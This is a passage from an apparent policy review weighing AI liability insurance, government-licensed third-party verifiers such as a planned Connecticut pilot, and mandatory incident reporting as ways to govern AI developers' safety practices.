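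CSIS replies to Sharkey and Abraham that most of its proposals would simply speed up the arrival of the market they expect. It adds that its proposed federal backstop for catastrophic losses would cost nothing if they are right, because the government would never have to pay. But even if the government never paid, developers who expected it to cover the worst losses would have less reason to prevent them.

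Sharkey and Abraham's optimism would look misplaced if, within a few years, most general liability policies excluded AI and separate policies still covered at most $50 million. CSIS would have been too pessimistic if small firms could easily buy useful cover by then without the new institutions it proposes.

### Who should check the safeguards

CSIS agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers failed as private regulators, and blames the insurers' lack of tools to see inside customers' systems. That explanation is largely right, because scans mostly show a network from outside, though Trout notes that partnerships with cloud companies now give some insurers a better view. CSIS also partly contradicts itself, saying first that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, and later that insurers priced risk without disciplining it.

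The CSIS paper's main remedy is for governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and paid for the paper. Connecticut plans to license up to five such bodies in a pilot from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and those that pass would have evidence to use in court.

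Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would choose the organisations that judge them. Weil would rather require liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they get it wrong. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, that state bills would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers relying on them would still have their own money at stake.

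Cyber insurance is a warning for Weil's plan too. Before 2019, some insurers quoted prices without seeing an application form, even though their own money was at stake. Competition can outweigh an insurer's financial incentive to check applicants.

The Connecticut pilot could provide some evidence, but careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, so a simple comparison with other companies would make the verifiers look better than they are. Better evidence would be how often verifiers fail a paying customer, and whether that customer then finds another verifier who passes the same system.

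### Whether rules set in advance would do better

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require AI companies to report harm and carry out tests and audits, instead of waiting for insurers to act. They point out that Congress passed its law on reporting cyber incidents only in 2022, 20 years after California's breach notification law, partly because officials had hoped insurers would collect the data.

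Weak results from insurance don't show that regulation would have worked better. In September 2026, four years after Congress passed the reporting law, the detailed rule was still pending. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Their case for mandatory reporting is stronger than their case for requiring specific safeguards, because a government can order every company to report without first knowing what makes AI safe.

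There is little disagreement about reporting. Trout supports California's SB 53, which makes large developers disclose their safeguards, and both CSIS and the blueprint call for companies to report severe incidents. Trout also argues that private and public rules can reinforce each other, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. But he accepts that private regulation might crowd out the government's expertise.

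The remaining dispute is over who should choose the safeguards. Researchers could compare developers just above the size threshold in a law like SB 53 with those just below it. If the required tests and audits did not change the failure rate, Schwarcz and Wolff's alternative would look no better than insurance. If failures fell among developers covered by the law but not among similar insured developers below the threshold, the case for letting insurers choose would be weak.
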